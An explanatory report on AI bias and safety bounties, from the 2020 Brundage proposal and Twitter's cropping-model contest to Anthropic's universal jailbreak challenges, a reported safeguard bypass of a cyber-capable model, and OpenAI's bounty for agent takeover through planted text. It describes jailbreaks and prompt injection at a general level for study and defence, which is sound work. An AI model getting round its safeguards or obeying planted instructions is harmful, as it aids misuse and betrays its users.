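# Bias and safety bounties for AI systems: the 2020 proposal and what became of it

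## What did the 2020 report propose, and why?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged AI developers to pilot bias and safety bounties. Both are based on the bug bounty, a software company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. In a bias bounty, a developer pays people who show that its AI system treats some groups unfairly or works worse for them. In a safety bounty, it pays people who show that the system behaves dangerously or that its safeguards fail.

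The report came out in April 2020 with 59 authors from about 30 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Oxford and Cambridge. It grew out of a workshop held in San Francisco a year earlier, which according to VentureBeat drew about 35 people from universities, industry laboratories and civil society groups. Only the five lead authors vouched for the whole text; authorship did not imply that the others agreed with every part. Bounties are the third of the report's ten recommendations and take up only a few pages.

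### How a security bug bounty works

A company starts by publishing rules that set the scope, meaning which systems people may test, which methods they may use, and which kinds of flaw will earn money. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises companies to make the scope as broad as they can, because real attackers ignore its limits. The guide also recommends a safe harbour, a promise that the company will treat good-faith testing as authorised and will not sue over it.

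Someone who finds a flaw then sends a private report, usually with a proof of concept, which is a small demonstration that the flaw is real. Staff triage the report by checking that it is valid, in scope and not a duplicate, and deciding how urgent it is. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps to coordinate such cases, divides this work into two steps: confirming that the report is accurate, then ranking it against everything else in the queue.

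Bug bounty programmes pay more for more severe flaws. Apple offers $2 million or more for the most critical ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, an interview with Katie Moussouris, who persuaded Microsoft and the Pentagon to start their programmes. The programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, and people who do the same work but report second or third get nothing, which Moussouris calls exploitative.

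Next the company writes and tests a fix, ideally letting the finder confirm that it works. Finally, the two sides agree on a disclosure date, and the company publishes an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the developer hears about the flaw first and the public hears later, on agreed terms. It can run without bounties, which CISA lists only as something to consider once the rest is in place. The advisory is the most important step for everybody outside the company, because until it appears only the finder and the company know about the flaw.

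### Claims that outsiders could not check

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI. The principles were not binding, and people outside a company usually could not tell whether it followed them. Brundage and colleagues compare the situation with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, norms and institutions around a manufacturer rather than on its publicity about safety. AI had few such safeguards, so a user with confidential documents could not check a translation service's promise of privacy, and a developer could not check whether its rivals were cutting corners. The second problem worried the authors because a company that suspects its competitors of cutting corners has a reason to do the same.

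The 2020 report proposed making more claims verifiable. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification, which in computer science means mathematical proof. "This system is fair" hardly meets the definition, but a statement that a system's error rates for two groups differ by less than a stated amount does.

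The report proposed bounties because people with no tie to a developer had "too little incentive, and no formal process" for seeking out and reporting problems of bias and safety, so few of them did. It argued that money and a proper channel would bring in more people to examine a system, making it likelier that someone would confirm or refute the developer's claims about it. Users who could report a problem to the company and get paid for it might also do so instead of taking it to the press, though the report said that going public is sometimes the right thing to do. As some evidence that bounties could work, it cited the many millions of dollars that security bounties had already paid out.

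The report gives two examples from outside any bounty programme, and both support the proposal less well than they seem to. One is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of software that US health systems used to pick out patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, but less is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

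A bias bounty should reward discoveries like this one, of a bias that affected millions of people and was hidden inside a commercial product. But a cash prize alone would probably not have produced it. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that researchers normally have to study proprietary algorithms from the outside, where they can document a disparity but only guess at its cause. Their team had a rich dataset on a live system, which let them trace the disparity to the choice of cost as the target. A bounty hunter with access only to the public product would not have had that data.

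The other example is the Apple Card. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur alleged on Twitter that the card's algorithm gave women lower credit limits. The complaint spread, and New York's financial regulator opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card. Brundage and colleagues cite the episode to show consumers using social media because they had no better option. Customers could not test their suspicion themselves, and the regulator took sixteen months to settle the matter. It found no fair lending violations, according to American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says*, and the inquiry ended in March 2021, almost a year after the 2020 report. A bounty desk at the bank could have taken in the complaint sooner, but people might not have believed the bank's own verdict.

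On safety, the authors had in mind properties that researchers were then trying to build into learning systems. One was safe exploration, meaning that a system learning by trial and error does no serious damage in the process. Another was robustness to distributional shift, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data. A developer who claimed that a system had either property could invite outsiders to try to disprove the claim. Standard measures for such properties were immature in 2020, and better ones would make bounty programmes easier to compare. The authors still wanted a way to report problems that existing measures miss.

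### Auditors, red teams, bounty hunters and incident databases

Bounties are one of four institutional mechanisms in the 2020 report, and its authors did not expect any of them to be enough alone. The mechanisms differ mainly in who looks for problems and how much they can see.

| Mechanism | Who looks | What they can see | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | An independent auditor | Confidential material, through secured access | A task force should study how to conduct and fund audits |
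| Red teaming | The developer's staff or specialists | The system and the organisation around it | Developers should run exercises and share their methods |
| Bias and safety bounties | Anyone unaffiliated with the developer | Mostly the trained system and its code | Developers should pilot them |
| Incident sharing | Other developers, researchers and the public | An account of what went wrong | Developers should share more, partly through joint databases |

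A developer may have good reasons to withhold trade secrets, personal data or a system that people could misuse, but it can also use those reasons as excuses to avoid scrutiny. Auditing addresses this problem by having an auditor examine the private material and tell everyone else whether the developer's statements are accurate. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors might assess the other mechanisms, for instance by judging how good a company's red teaming is.

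Red teaming, a structured effort to find flaws by thinking as an attacker would, addresses risks that a system's builders did not foresee. It draws mainly on a company's own resources. Insiders know the system, but the company chooses who examines it, and few AI developers in 2020 had the right expertise. The authors therefore proposed a professional community of AI red teamers that would work across companies. A bounty is open to even more people, including those no company would have thought of hiring, but it gives them less of the system to examine.

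Incident sharing means reporting AI incidents after they happen. An AI incident is a case in which a system's undesired or unexpected behaviour caused harm or could have. People can learn from these reports what to ask other developers about. But a company that publishes its failures bears all the damage to its reputation, while everyone who reads about them benefits, so companies left to themselves report their successes instead. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it gets worse when a company cannot trust its competitors to publish their failures too.

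The authors therefore ask for a neutral third party to collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names, an organisation to run a secure database, and researchers to search it for patterns. The Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups, had already begun an AI Incident Database, which volunteers and contractors filled from public sources.

### Where the idea came from and what it left open

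Two people should share the credit for the idea of bias bounties. JB Rubinovitz, one of the 2020 report's authors, wrote a blog post about them in 2018, and Amit Elazari Bar On, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, proposed an "algorithmic bug bounty" the same year. VentureBeat credited the idea to Rubinovitz.

The two started from different complaints. Elazari Bar On's *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms* focused mostly on the law. People who audit algorithms from outside often have to create fake accounts or collect data automatically. *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, Elazari's slides for a talk on the proposal, reproduces the clauses in Facebook's terms of service that barred both without permission, and US anti-hacking law could make such testing legally risky. Security researchers had faced the same threat until bounty contracts gave them permission to test as well as payment.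 Elazari Bar On wanted a similar market for "bias bugs" and deceptive algorithms, but expected it to take years, because a bias bug would first have to cost a company as much as a large data breach. Programmes might begin without payment, or with a few invited researchers.

Rubinovitz's *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* begins by arguing that companies kept releasing biased systems and suffered nothing worse than bad press, while the people affected got, at best, an apology and a fix. The post bases its prices on security bounties, which ranged from $100 to $1,000 for an average company on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes, and reached $31,337 at Google. It suggests that large companies already set up to run bug bounties could start voluntarily, or that governments could require programmes, most easily for software they use themselves.

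The company would define bias according to its own values. That looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because the company would decide what it can be accused of, and someone harmed in a way it does not recognise would get nothing. What Brundage and colleagues say about codes of conduct contains a partial reply, which is that a developer that publishes a standard, even a self-serving one, has conceded that it may be judged by it.

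Drawing on Rubinovitz's post, the 2020 report lists six matters that anyone setting up a programme would have to settle:

- how much to pay for problems of different scale and severity;
- how to invite submissions and evaluate them;
- how to disclose the problems that people find, and do so promptly;
- what kind of interface lets people report bias and safety problems in a system already in use;
- how to handle the reports and put fixes into service;
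- how to avoid perverse incentives.

Elazari Bar On's main concern, legal protection for the tester, is not among them.

Evaluating reports has since become harder. Rubinovitz acknowledged that false reports were perhaps the most common complaint about security bounties, but thought that companies whose business is ranking content could cope. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google stopped taking reports of product flaws through the bounty for its open-source software, because automated submissions had surged and the vast majority were invalid. That programme covers ordinary software, where a reviewer can usually run the code to check for the flaw, whereas dismissing a claim of unfair treatment takes more judgement.

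Whether a bounty helps anyone outside the company depends on disclosure. The authors note that even a publicly advertised programme may keep its submissions private, and that without explicit rules for handling them it "will provide little assurance". Moussouris told Computer Weekly that many companies offering security bounties make researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement before paying them, and that some then leave the flaw unfixed.

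The authors base their discussion of perverse incentives on an earlier talk by Moussouris, reported in Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*. Prizes of $250,000 can tempt skilled people to wait for a company's mistakes instead of joining it and preventing them. Uber capped its bounties at $10,000 but paid $100,000 to a hacker who had taken 57 million records, which showed others that stealing more data raises the payment. A safety bounty that paid by the scale of harm demonstrated could similarly encourage hunters to demonstrate greater harm.

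The authors also concede that the analogy with security is imperfect. Security researchers had norms, though no consensus, for disclosing flaws unknown to the vendor. Commonly, the finder gives the vendor a fixed period to respond before going public. AI had no comparable norms, and some faults in AI systems have no ready fix. The authors suggest that a developer should sometimes pay for reports of such faults anyway, because an accurate warning is useful to users and few people claim that AI systems are fully robust. A fault in a model that many products already depend on would need more careful handling. There might also be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance. The authors claim only that bounties might increase scrutiny above its 2020 level.

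Their doubts extend to verifiable claims in general. People care more about broad properties, but narrow ones are easier to check. A verifiable claim may also go unchecked. Even when someone proves a claim false, the people a system harms may lack the power to make the developer act, so the authors think regulation is also necessary.

Twelve of them restated the case in *Science* the following year, with more emphasis on the history of software security (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*). Software vendors and independent security researchers had begun as adversaries, and bounties gave the researchers an income and the vendors time to repair a flaw before it became public. Academics and journalists who exposed harms from AI were still at the adversarial stage, where they had limited access and developers were hostile to them. The paper could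 also cite a first experiment, Twitter's offer of bounties for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm.

The *Science* article also states that bounties "do not shift the burden from AI developers", who should themselves put more resources into finding and fixing problems before release. The 2020 text had left this condition mostly implicit. Companies that run security bounties often don't meet it. Moussouris told Computer Weekly that some treat bounties as a substitute for secure coding and proper testing, and that even well-funded programmes often have "a big pile of unfixed bugs".

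## What happened when bias bounties were tried?

Twitter ran the first bias bounty in the summer of 2021, on its photo preview software. Users had already exposed faults in that software without being paid. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted that the previews favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests over the following weekend, and some of their posts drew hundreds of thousands of likes.

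Twitter cropped each preview around the point that a saliency model predicted people would look at first. Developers train such models on records of people's eye movements, so the models can pick up viewers' unconscious preferences. Twitter's researchers spent four months testing theirs and found that it tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. The company began to phase it out in May 2021. Kyra Yee, one of the researchers, told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that this study was "pretty limited in scope", partly because it had reduced race to Black and white. A contest might turn up harms that her team had not thought to look for.

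### Twitter's contest

Twitter called its contest a one-off in the announcement, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), and supplied the trained model and the cropping code. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between 30 July and 6 August. Each entry had to include a written account of the harm, a self-assigned score, and the code and data judges would need to reproduce the result. The five awards totalled $7,000: $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable entry.

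Scoring was the hardest part to design because, as Yee told Tech Brew, people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, describe the rubric that Twitter settled on. An entry first earned points for the type of harm. Denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or finances, and harms from ordinary photographs earned more than harms that required a doctored image. Judges then multiplied the points according to:

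- how severe the harm was, and whether the entry measured it along more than one line of identity, such as race and age together;
- how many users it affected;
- how likely it was or, for doctored images, how little skill an attacker would need;
- how well the entrant justified the method and demonstrated the harm;
- how creative the entry was.

Around 30 entries arrived, most of them in the last few hours, and the team had less than 48 hours to grade them. The four judges included Ariel Herbert-Voss, a co-author of the 2020 report, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security. First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, who found that the model favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. The Next Web (2021) reported that his entry showed the algorithm could amplify society's expectations of beauty. Other winners found that the model rarely picked out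 people in wheelchairs, preferred emoji with lighter skin, and favoured English text over Arabic script in memes.

These results went well beyond Twitter's own study. Entrants could publish them after a set period without asking the company, so the contest met the 2020 report's condition that a programme should have explicit disclosure rules. But it was an easy test, because Twitter had already admitted that the model was biased and had partly withdrawn it. The results therefore did not threaten any claim that the company still wanted to defend.

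### The critics and what can be said in reply

*Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a January 2022 report by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, includes a case study of the contest. The League's research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, had praised parts of the rubric to Tech Brew, especially the extra points for explaining how a bias hurts a community. But Costanza-Chock objected to the points for the number of people affected, because the worst harms often fall on small groups and entrants chasing points would have less reason to look for biases against trans people, for example.

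The severity multiplier could make up for a small group's size, and the finding about wheelchairs did win a prize. But Twitter never published the winners' scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much severity and group size each affected the results. The League called this "a missed opportunity for transparency" and wanted clearer definitions and better reasons for the weights. There is some evidence that the rubric undervalued good work. Twitter's staff and judges added honourable mentions at the last minute for entries that had scored too low to win but contained important findings.

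The League also complained that Twitter gave neither money nor recognition to the people who had raised the problem in 2020. Security bounties reward the first finder, but Twitter's rules required entrants to go substantially beyond what it had already published. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, agreed that companies had been getting "essentially free labor" from users who raised such problems. The bounty rewarded only later finders, although a retrospective award would have cost Twitter little.

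Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated decisions, objected to the choice of target. Kucenko and colleagues quote him calling the cropping model a "relatively unimportant algorithm", while the systems that ordered timelines and targeted advertisements stayed closed. He also thought the prizes were small, and blamed companies' incentives. He argued that companies pay well for security flaws because regulators and customers punish them for breaches, but that people harmed by bias are not paying customers and enforcement is weak.

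In Twitter's defence, the model had been cropping pictures for about 200 million daily users since 2018. The team had only four weeks to organise the contest and had to win over the company's lawyers and security staff. The code was already public, which eased worries about trade secrets. That explains why Twitter started with this model, but it also means the contest provides little evidence that a company would open up a system it still depends on.

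Paola Lopez argued that Twitter could claim transparency without granting "meaningful access to the inner workings" of the tool. Entrants could feed in images and get back scores, heat maps and crops, but could not see why one face scored higher than another. Kucenko and colleagues nevertheless classify the contest as "open box", because Twitter supplied more than the public product. Both descriptions can be right, since someone can have a neural network's code and run it without knowing why it produces the scores it does. The access was evidently enough for the narrower task of demonstrating a bias.

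Lopez also objected that Twitter got a great deal of research for its $7,000, while about 25 entrants worked unpaid. She sees the contest as part of how Twitter stabilised its position, by turning a protest against the company into something it managed itself. However, she said in the Weizenbaum Institute interview *Paola Lopez addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias* that the format might be a good way to deal with bias as long as participants are paid adequately.

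The League's report recasts such disputes as design choices. Organisers decide whether to pay per finding, by contract or by salary; whether to admit everyone or only invited people; how long to run the programme; how much access to the system to give; and who handles the reports. They also decide whether finders may publish, and whether to accept reports about companies that never agreed to testing. Most security programmes run through a few commercial platforms, which depend on the target companies for income and usually let those companies keep reports secret. The League therefore wanted guaranteed public disclosure and more legal protection for researchers who test a system without its owner's consent.

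### A bounty that a computer could judge

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed replacing the panel of judges with a program that would check each submission and repair the model. The scheme is for models that predict something with a known right answer, such as whether a person has a job. It counts a model as biased if the model could make fewer errors on some group.

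A bounty hunter submits two pieces of code. The first, g, picks out a group of cases, and the second, h, is a replacement model that makes fewer errors on that group. Requiring h helps distinguish bias from errors that occur because the cases are hard. For example, a face recognition system will do badly on blurry photographs, but this doesn't count as bias if no model can do better on them.

When a submission passes, the system uses h for cases in the group and the old model for all other cases. Suppose the group makes up a share μ of all cases and h lowers its error rate by Δ. The error rate outside the group doesn't change, so the overall error rate falls by μΔ. If a group makes up 10% of cases and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.10 × 10, or 1 percentage point.

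Groups can overlap, so a repair for young people might undo an earlier one for women. After each update, the program rechecks the groups it has already repaired. If any have become noticeably worse off, it goes back to using an earlier version of the model for those groups.

Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying hunters in proportion to μΔ. Since total error cannot fall below zero, the organiser can then work out the maximum payout in advance. But the formula has the same flaw that Costanza-Chock saw in Twitter's rubric:

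| Group's share of cases (μ) | Fall in the group's error rate (Δ) | Fall in total error (μΔ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 points | 0.2 points |
| 40% | 1 point | 0.4 points |

A hunter who greatly improves the model's performance for the small group earns half as much as one who barely improves it for the large group. An organiser could pay for the improvement (Δ) alone, regardless of group size, but would lose the simple cap on payouts. Small groups also provide few test cases, so an apparent improvement may be luck.

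To guard against luck and cheating, the program tests every submission on held-out data, which the hunters have never seen. Otherwise someone could collect examples on which the model happened to fail and write an h to fit them. A hunter might still learn about the held-out data by submitting many entries and studying the verdicts. The program therefore reveals only whether it accepted an entry, and it accepts only entries whose measured μΔ exceeds a threshold. Each acceptance lowers total error by at least a minimum amount, so the number of acceptances is limited, which restricts how much hunters can learn from the verdicts. As a result, a modest increase in held-out data lets the program handle far more submissions.

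The threshold can disadvantage small groups even more than the payments do. If it is 0.75 percentage points, a group that makes up 0.5% of cases can never qualify, because removing all its errors would lower total error by at most 0.5 points. The organiser can lower the threshold, but under the paper's basic guarantee, halving it requires about eight times as much held-out data.

In spring 2022, 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania took part in a simplified version of the bounty, without the protection against repeated guessing. They looked for improvements to models that made predictions from US census data. Teams that combined their own exploration of the data with automated search reduced error further than teams that relied on automation alone, which is some evidence that a crowd of people adds something to automated search.

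One of the best teams made 15 successful updates and cut total error from 28.0% to 16.7%. About 97% of that improvement came from its first two groups, men and women, who together covered everyone in the data. In effect, the team had replaced a weak model, and it would have earned nearly all its money for that under payment by μΔ. Its last update cut the error rate from 56% to 32% for a group that made up 0.09% of cases, which lowered total error by about 0.02 percentage points.

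The scheme cannot detect a bias caused by gathering the wrong data. If the data leave out some kinds of people, or the facts that would best predict their outcomes, the model may look as good as it can be. The authors reply that a group whose error stays high after many hunters have tried to reduce it probably needs better data. That would not help where the recorded answer is the problem, as in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A model that predicted the cost of care perfectly would pass every test and still underestimate how ill Black patients were. The scheme also could not have scored the entries in Twitter's contest, because a photograph has no correct crop.

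Within those limits, it would let a developer claim that nobody has yet found a group for which the model can be improved by more than a stated amount, and outsiders could keep testing that claim.

### The programmes that followed

Forrester, a market research firm, predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*. HackerOne told Built In that "a handful" of technology companies were exploring the idea. Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounty programmes in November 2024 and found five, all run by American organisations. Twitter was still the only company that had offered a public bounty on its own AI system.

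| Programme | Task | What participants received | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Find harms in an image-cropping model | The model and its code | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group | 15,000 computer-generated faces | $16,000 |
| US Defense Department, 2024 | Find biased answers from a language model | A chat interface | $24,000 |
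| Bugcrowd, from 2024 | Find bias in clients' language models | Depends on the client; vetted researchers only | Depends on the client |
| Humane Intelligence, from 2024 | Three challenges on different themes | Datasets | About $10,000 each |

The count of five overstates how often the idea was tried, because two of them did not ask people to examine a developer's product. Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit founded by the organisers of Twitter's contest, scored entrants on how accurately and evenly their own models labelled faces. An entry with the OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government, mentions tentative commitments to at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues could not find those bounties or any announcement of who had won the first.

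In May 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Chowdhury, opened the first of ten planned challenges to participants of all skill levels. Beginners wrote prompts to make a language model produce false, biased or misleading answers, while advanced entrants built a tool to predict which prompts would succeed. The second challenge involved detecting extremist propaganda in images, and the third involved choosing sites for planting trees in India. These challenges may well train people to assess AI systems, which was one of the organisation's aims, but they provide little evidence about whether any particular system is fair.

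The Defense Department's programme came closer to the original proposal. For six weeks, the public in the United States could question an open-source language model about situations relevant to the military, without any coding. The winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" The department had announced a second bounty, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about it.

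Guidance from both the British government and the US standards agency NIST recommends bias bounties, but the drawbacks for a company are easier to see than the benefits. Twitter's openness led to an NBC News headline that called its algorithm racist, "ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". A company may also learn that it has to rebuild or retire a model. Elazari Bar On's prediction that a market for bias bounties would take years to develop has so far held up better than Forrester's. Chowdhury had hoped to turn Twitter's contest into a permanent programme, but the company's ethics team no longer exists.

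### Who takes part, and who defines bias

Twitter's organisers reported entries from around the world, some from people with no expertise in machine learning. But when Kucenko and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of winners across the programmes, they found mostly engineers, computer scientists and others with quantitative training. One exception was Humane Intelligence's tree-planting challenge, which accepted position papers as well as code and had winners from ecology and economics. Technical skill helps in a contest that asks for working code, so this pattern may reflect the tasks more than any lack of interest among other people.

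*Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a study of a workshop with queer participants led by Nathan Dennler, one of the survey's authors, raises a deeper objection. Its co-authors included Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, who had both helped to run Twitter's contest. According to Kucenko and colleagues' summary, participants feared that companies would neglect queer users because there are few of them, and that taking part could expose people to abusive material or force them to reveal their identity. They also saw a conflict of interest in a company running a bounty on itself, and pointed out that a bounty can improve a system but offers no way to question whether it should exist. The study concludes that bounties "cannot be effective" unless the affected communities own them.

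Concerns raised in a workshop do not establish that company-run bounties fail, and Twitter's contest did expose harms to several minorities. The argument about ownership is stronger for defining bias, because Rubinovitz's original proposal let the company decide what counted, and Twitter wrote its own rubric, though it consulted the judges. A community that ran its own bounty could set the definition and the rewards, but it would still need the company's permission to see inside a private system. Kucenko and colleagues expect companies to see even joint design as an extra burden, and recommend trying it in case studies first.

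A copy of Humane Intelligence's *Programs and services* lists two planned challenges on FarmerChat, an AI assistant for small farmers in Africa and India. The challenges are meant to draw on the experience of women farmers. The listing gives no dates.

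## What do AI companies pay outsiders to find?

Companies largely did not offer bias bounties after Twitter's contest, but several of the largest AI developers funded safety bounties, the other half of the 2020 proposal. They offer most of the money for finding jailbreaks and ways to hijack AI agents. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. An agent is a system that acts for its user by browsing the web, sending messages or running software.

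### A broad contest in 2022

OpenAI started with much wider criteria. In its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, people submitted problematic outputs from its new chatbot. An internal panel gave equal weight to whether the feedback helped OpenAI understand harms that could arise in ordinary use rather than from attacks, whether it was new or improved the company's understanding, and whether it suggested ways to hear from a wider range of people. Patrick Levermore, who studied safety bounties in 2023 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports that OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 of them $500 each in credits for using its models. OpenAI did not publish the entries.

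One researcher thought that none of the submissions had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable. The entries added examples of known problems but revealed no new kinds of failure, and the company's other testing had produced more useful examples. The researcher mostly blamed the way OpenAI had set up the contest, and would have asked each entrant for a portfolio of examples showing one specific problem. This is one person's opinion of a contest with small prizes, so it is weak evidence against broad bounties.

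OpenAI opened a security bounty in April 2023 that excluded model safety problems. It argued that these were not discrete bugs it could fix directly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

### Anthropic's search for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handled that difficulty by choosing a narrow target. It already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. In August 2024 it added a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* promised invited participants early access to unreleased safeguards. A jailbreak would count as universal if it made the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Axios' *Anthropic wants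 to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that the company would accept only flaws that consistently produced a variety of bad outputs.

The safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that check both the user's request and the model's answer and block what they judge dangerous. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed, so that they can tell a recipe for mustard from one for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first large test, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The reward was up to $15,000, and nobody found such a method. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, so it might not have been practical to deploy.

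Anthropic then improved the system and, for a week in February 2025, let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. There were no prizes at first, but two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid both advertised prizes and gave awards to the other two winners, for a total of $55,000.

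The 339 participants worked about 3,700 hours in total. The prize money averages roughly $15 an hour, but 335 participants received none. Paola Lopez's complaint about unpaid work in Twitter's contest therefore applies here too, although some participants joined before any prize money was offered.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and patched the system.

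In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for another invitation-only round, again limited to universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the round ended, the company moved participants to a successor programme for a newer model and kept taking applications. It also began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on social media or public forums.

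### A narrow bypass with large consequences

By 2026 the company was also worried about cyberattacks. Its model Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and classifiers were meant to stop the public from using the most dangerous of those skills. According to SC Media, a public bounty on these safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. In a private bounty with 2,000 submissions, participants found neither kind.

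Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. This is the developer's own assessment, though the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier.

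Anthropic's jailbreak bounties of 2024 and 2025 advertised rewards only for universal jailbreaks, so a bypass this narrow would not have qualified. The company has since opened a programme on HackerOne for any potential cyber jailbreak in Fable 5, but it has not announced reward amounts.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company is also drafting a severity scale, because developers and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one. The draft that Anthropic published rates a jailbreak on four points:

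- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If attackers gain nothing new, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are. The same output's level can therefore fall to 0 over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects it.

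### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI resumed paying the general public for safety findings in March 2026. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers three groups of problems (OpenAI, 2026).

The first group, which concerns agents, comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks in which an outsider plants text that takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. It also pays for reports of an agent acting harmfully without an attacker, if the finder can show "plausible and material harm".

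To qualify, a takeover must work at least half the time. AI models can respond differently to the same input, so staff need a rule like this to confirm a report and later check the fix. But the rule excludes attacks that could affect many users. An attack that works one time in ten would take over about 100 agents if 1,000 read the planted text.

The other two groups protect OpenAI more than its users. One covers leaks of the company's proprietary information, including details of how its models reason. The other covers ways of evading bans, bypassing controls on automated use and manipulating the signals that mark an account as trustworthy.

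Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI gives the example of making a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. More serious jailbreaks belong in private campaigns on particular harms, which researchers must apply to join. In July 2026, OpenAI turned one of these campaigns into a permanent programme, the Bio Bounty, and doubled its top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat a predefined biosafety challenge, and OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won the previous round.

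Security flaws can earn far more than safety problems. The top reward in OpenAI's security bounty was $20,000 in 2023 and rose to $100,000 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. It rose again in November 2026, to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The news site DIGIT reports that the public safety bounty pays up to $7,500, but OpenAI's own announcement does not include that figure. If that figure is right, the top security reward is about 23 times the top public safety reward.

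Typical payments for safety and security flaws were much closer when the safety programme opened. DIGIT found that the first two safety rewards averaged $500, while security rewards over the previous three months had averaged $591. Two payments are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI has since raised its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws, with midpoints more than quadrupling on average. Still, the highest rewards fit Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument that companies pay most for the flaws that customers and regulators punish them for.

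### Other developers, and a contest run by a third party

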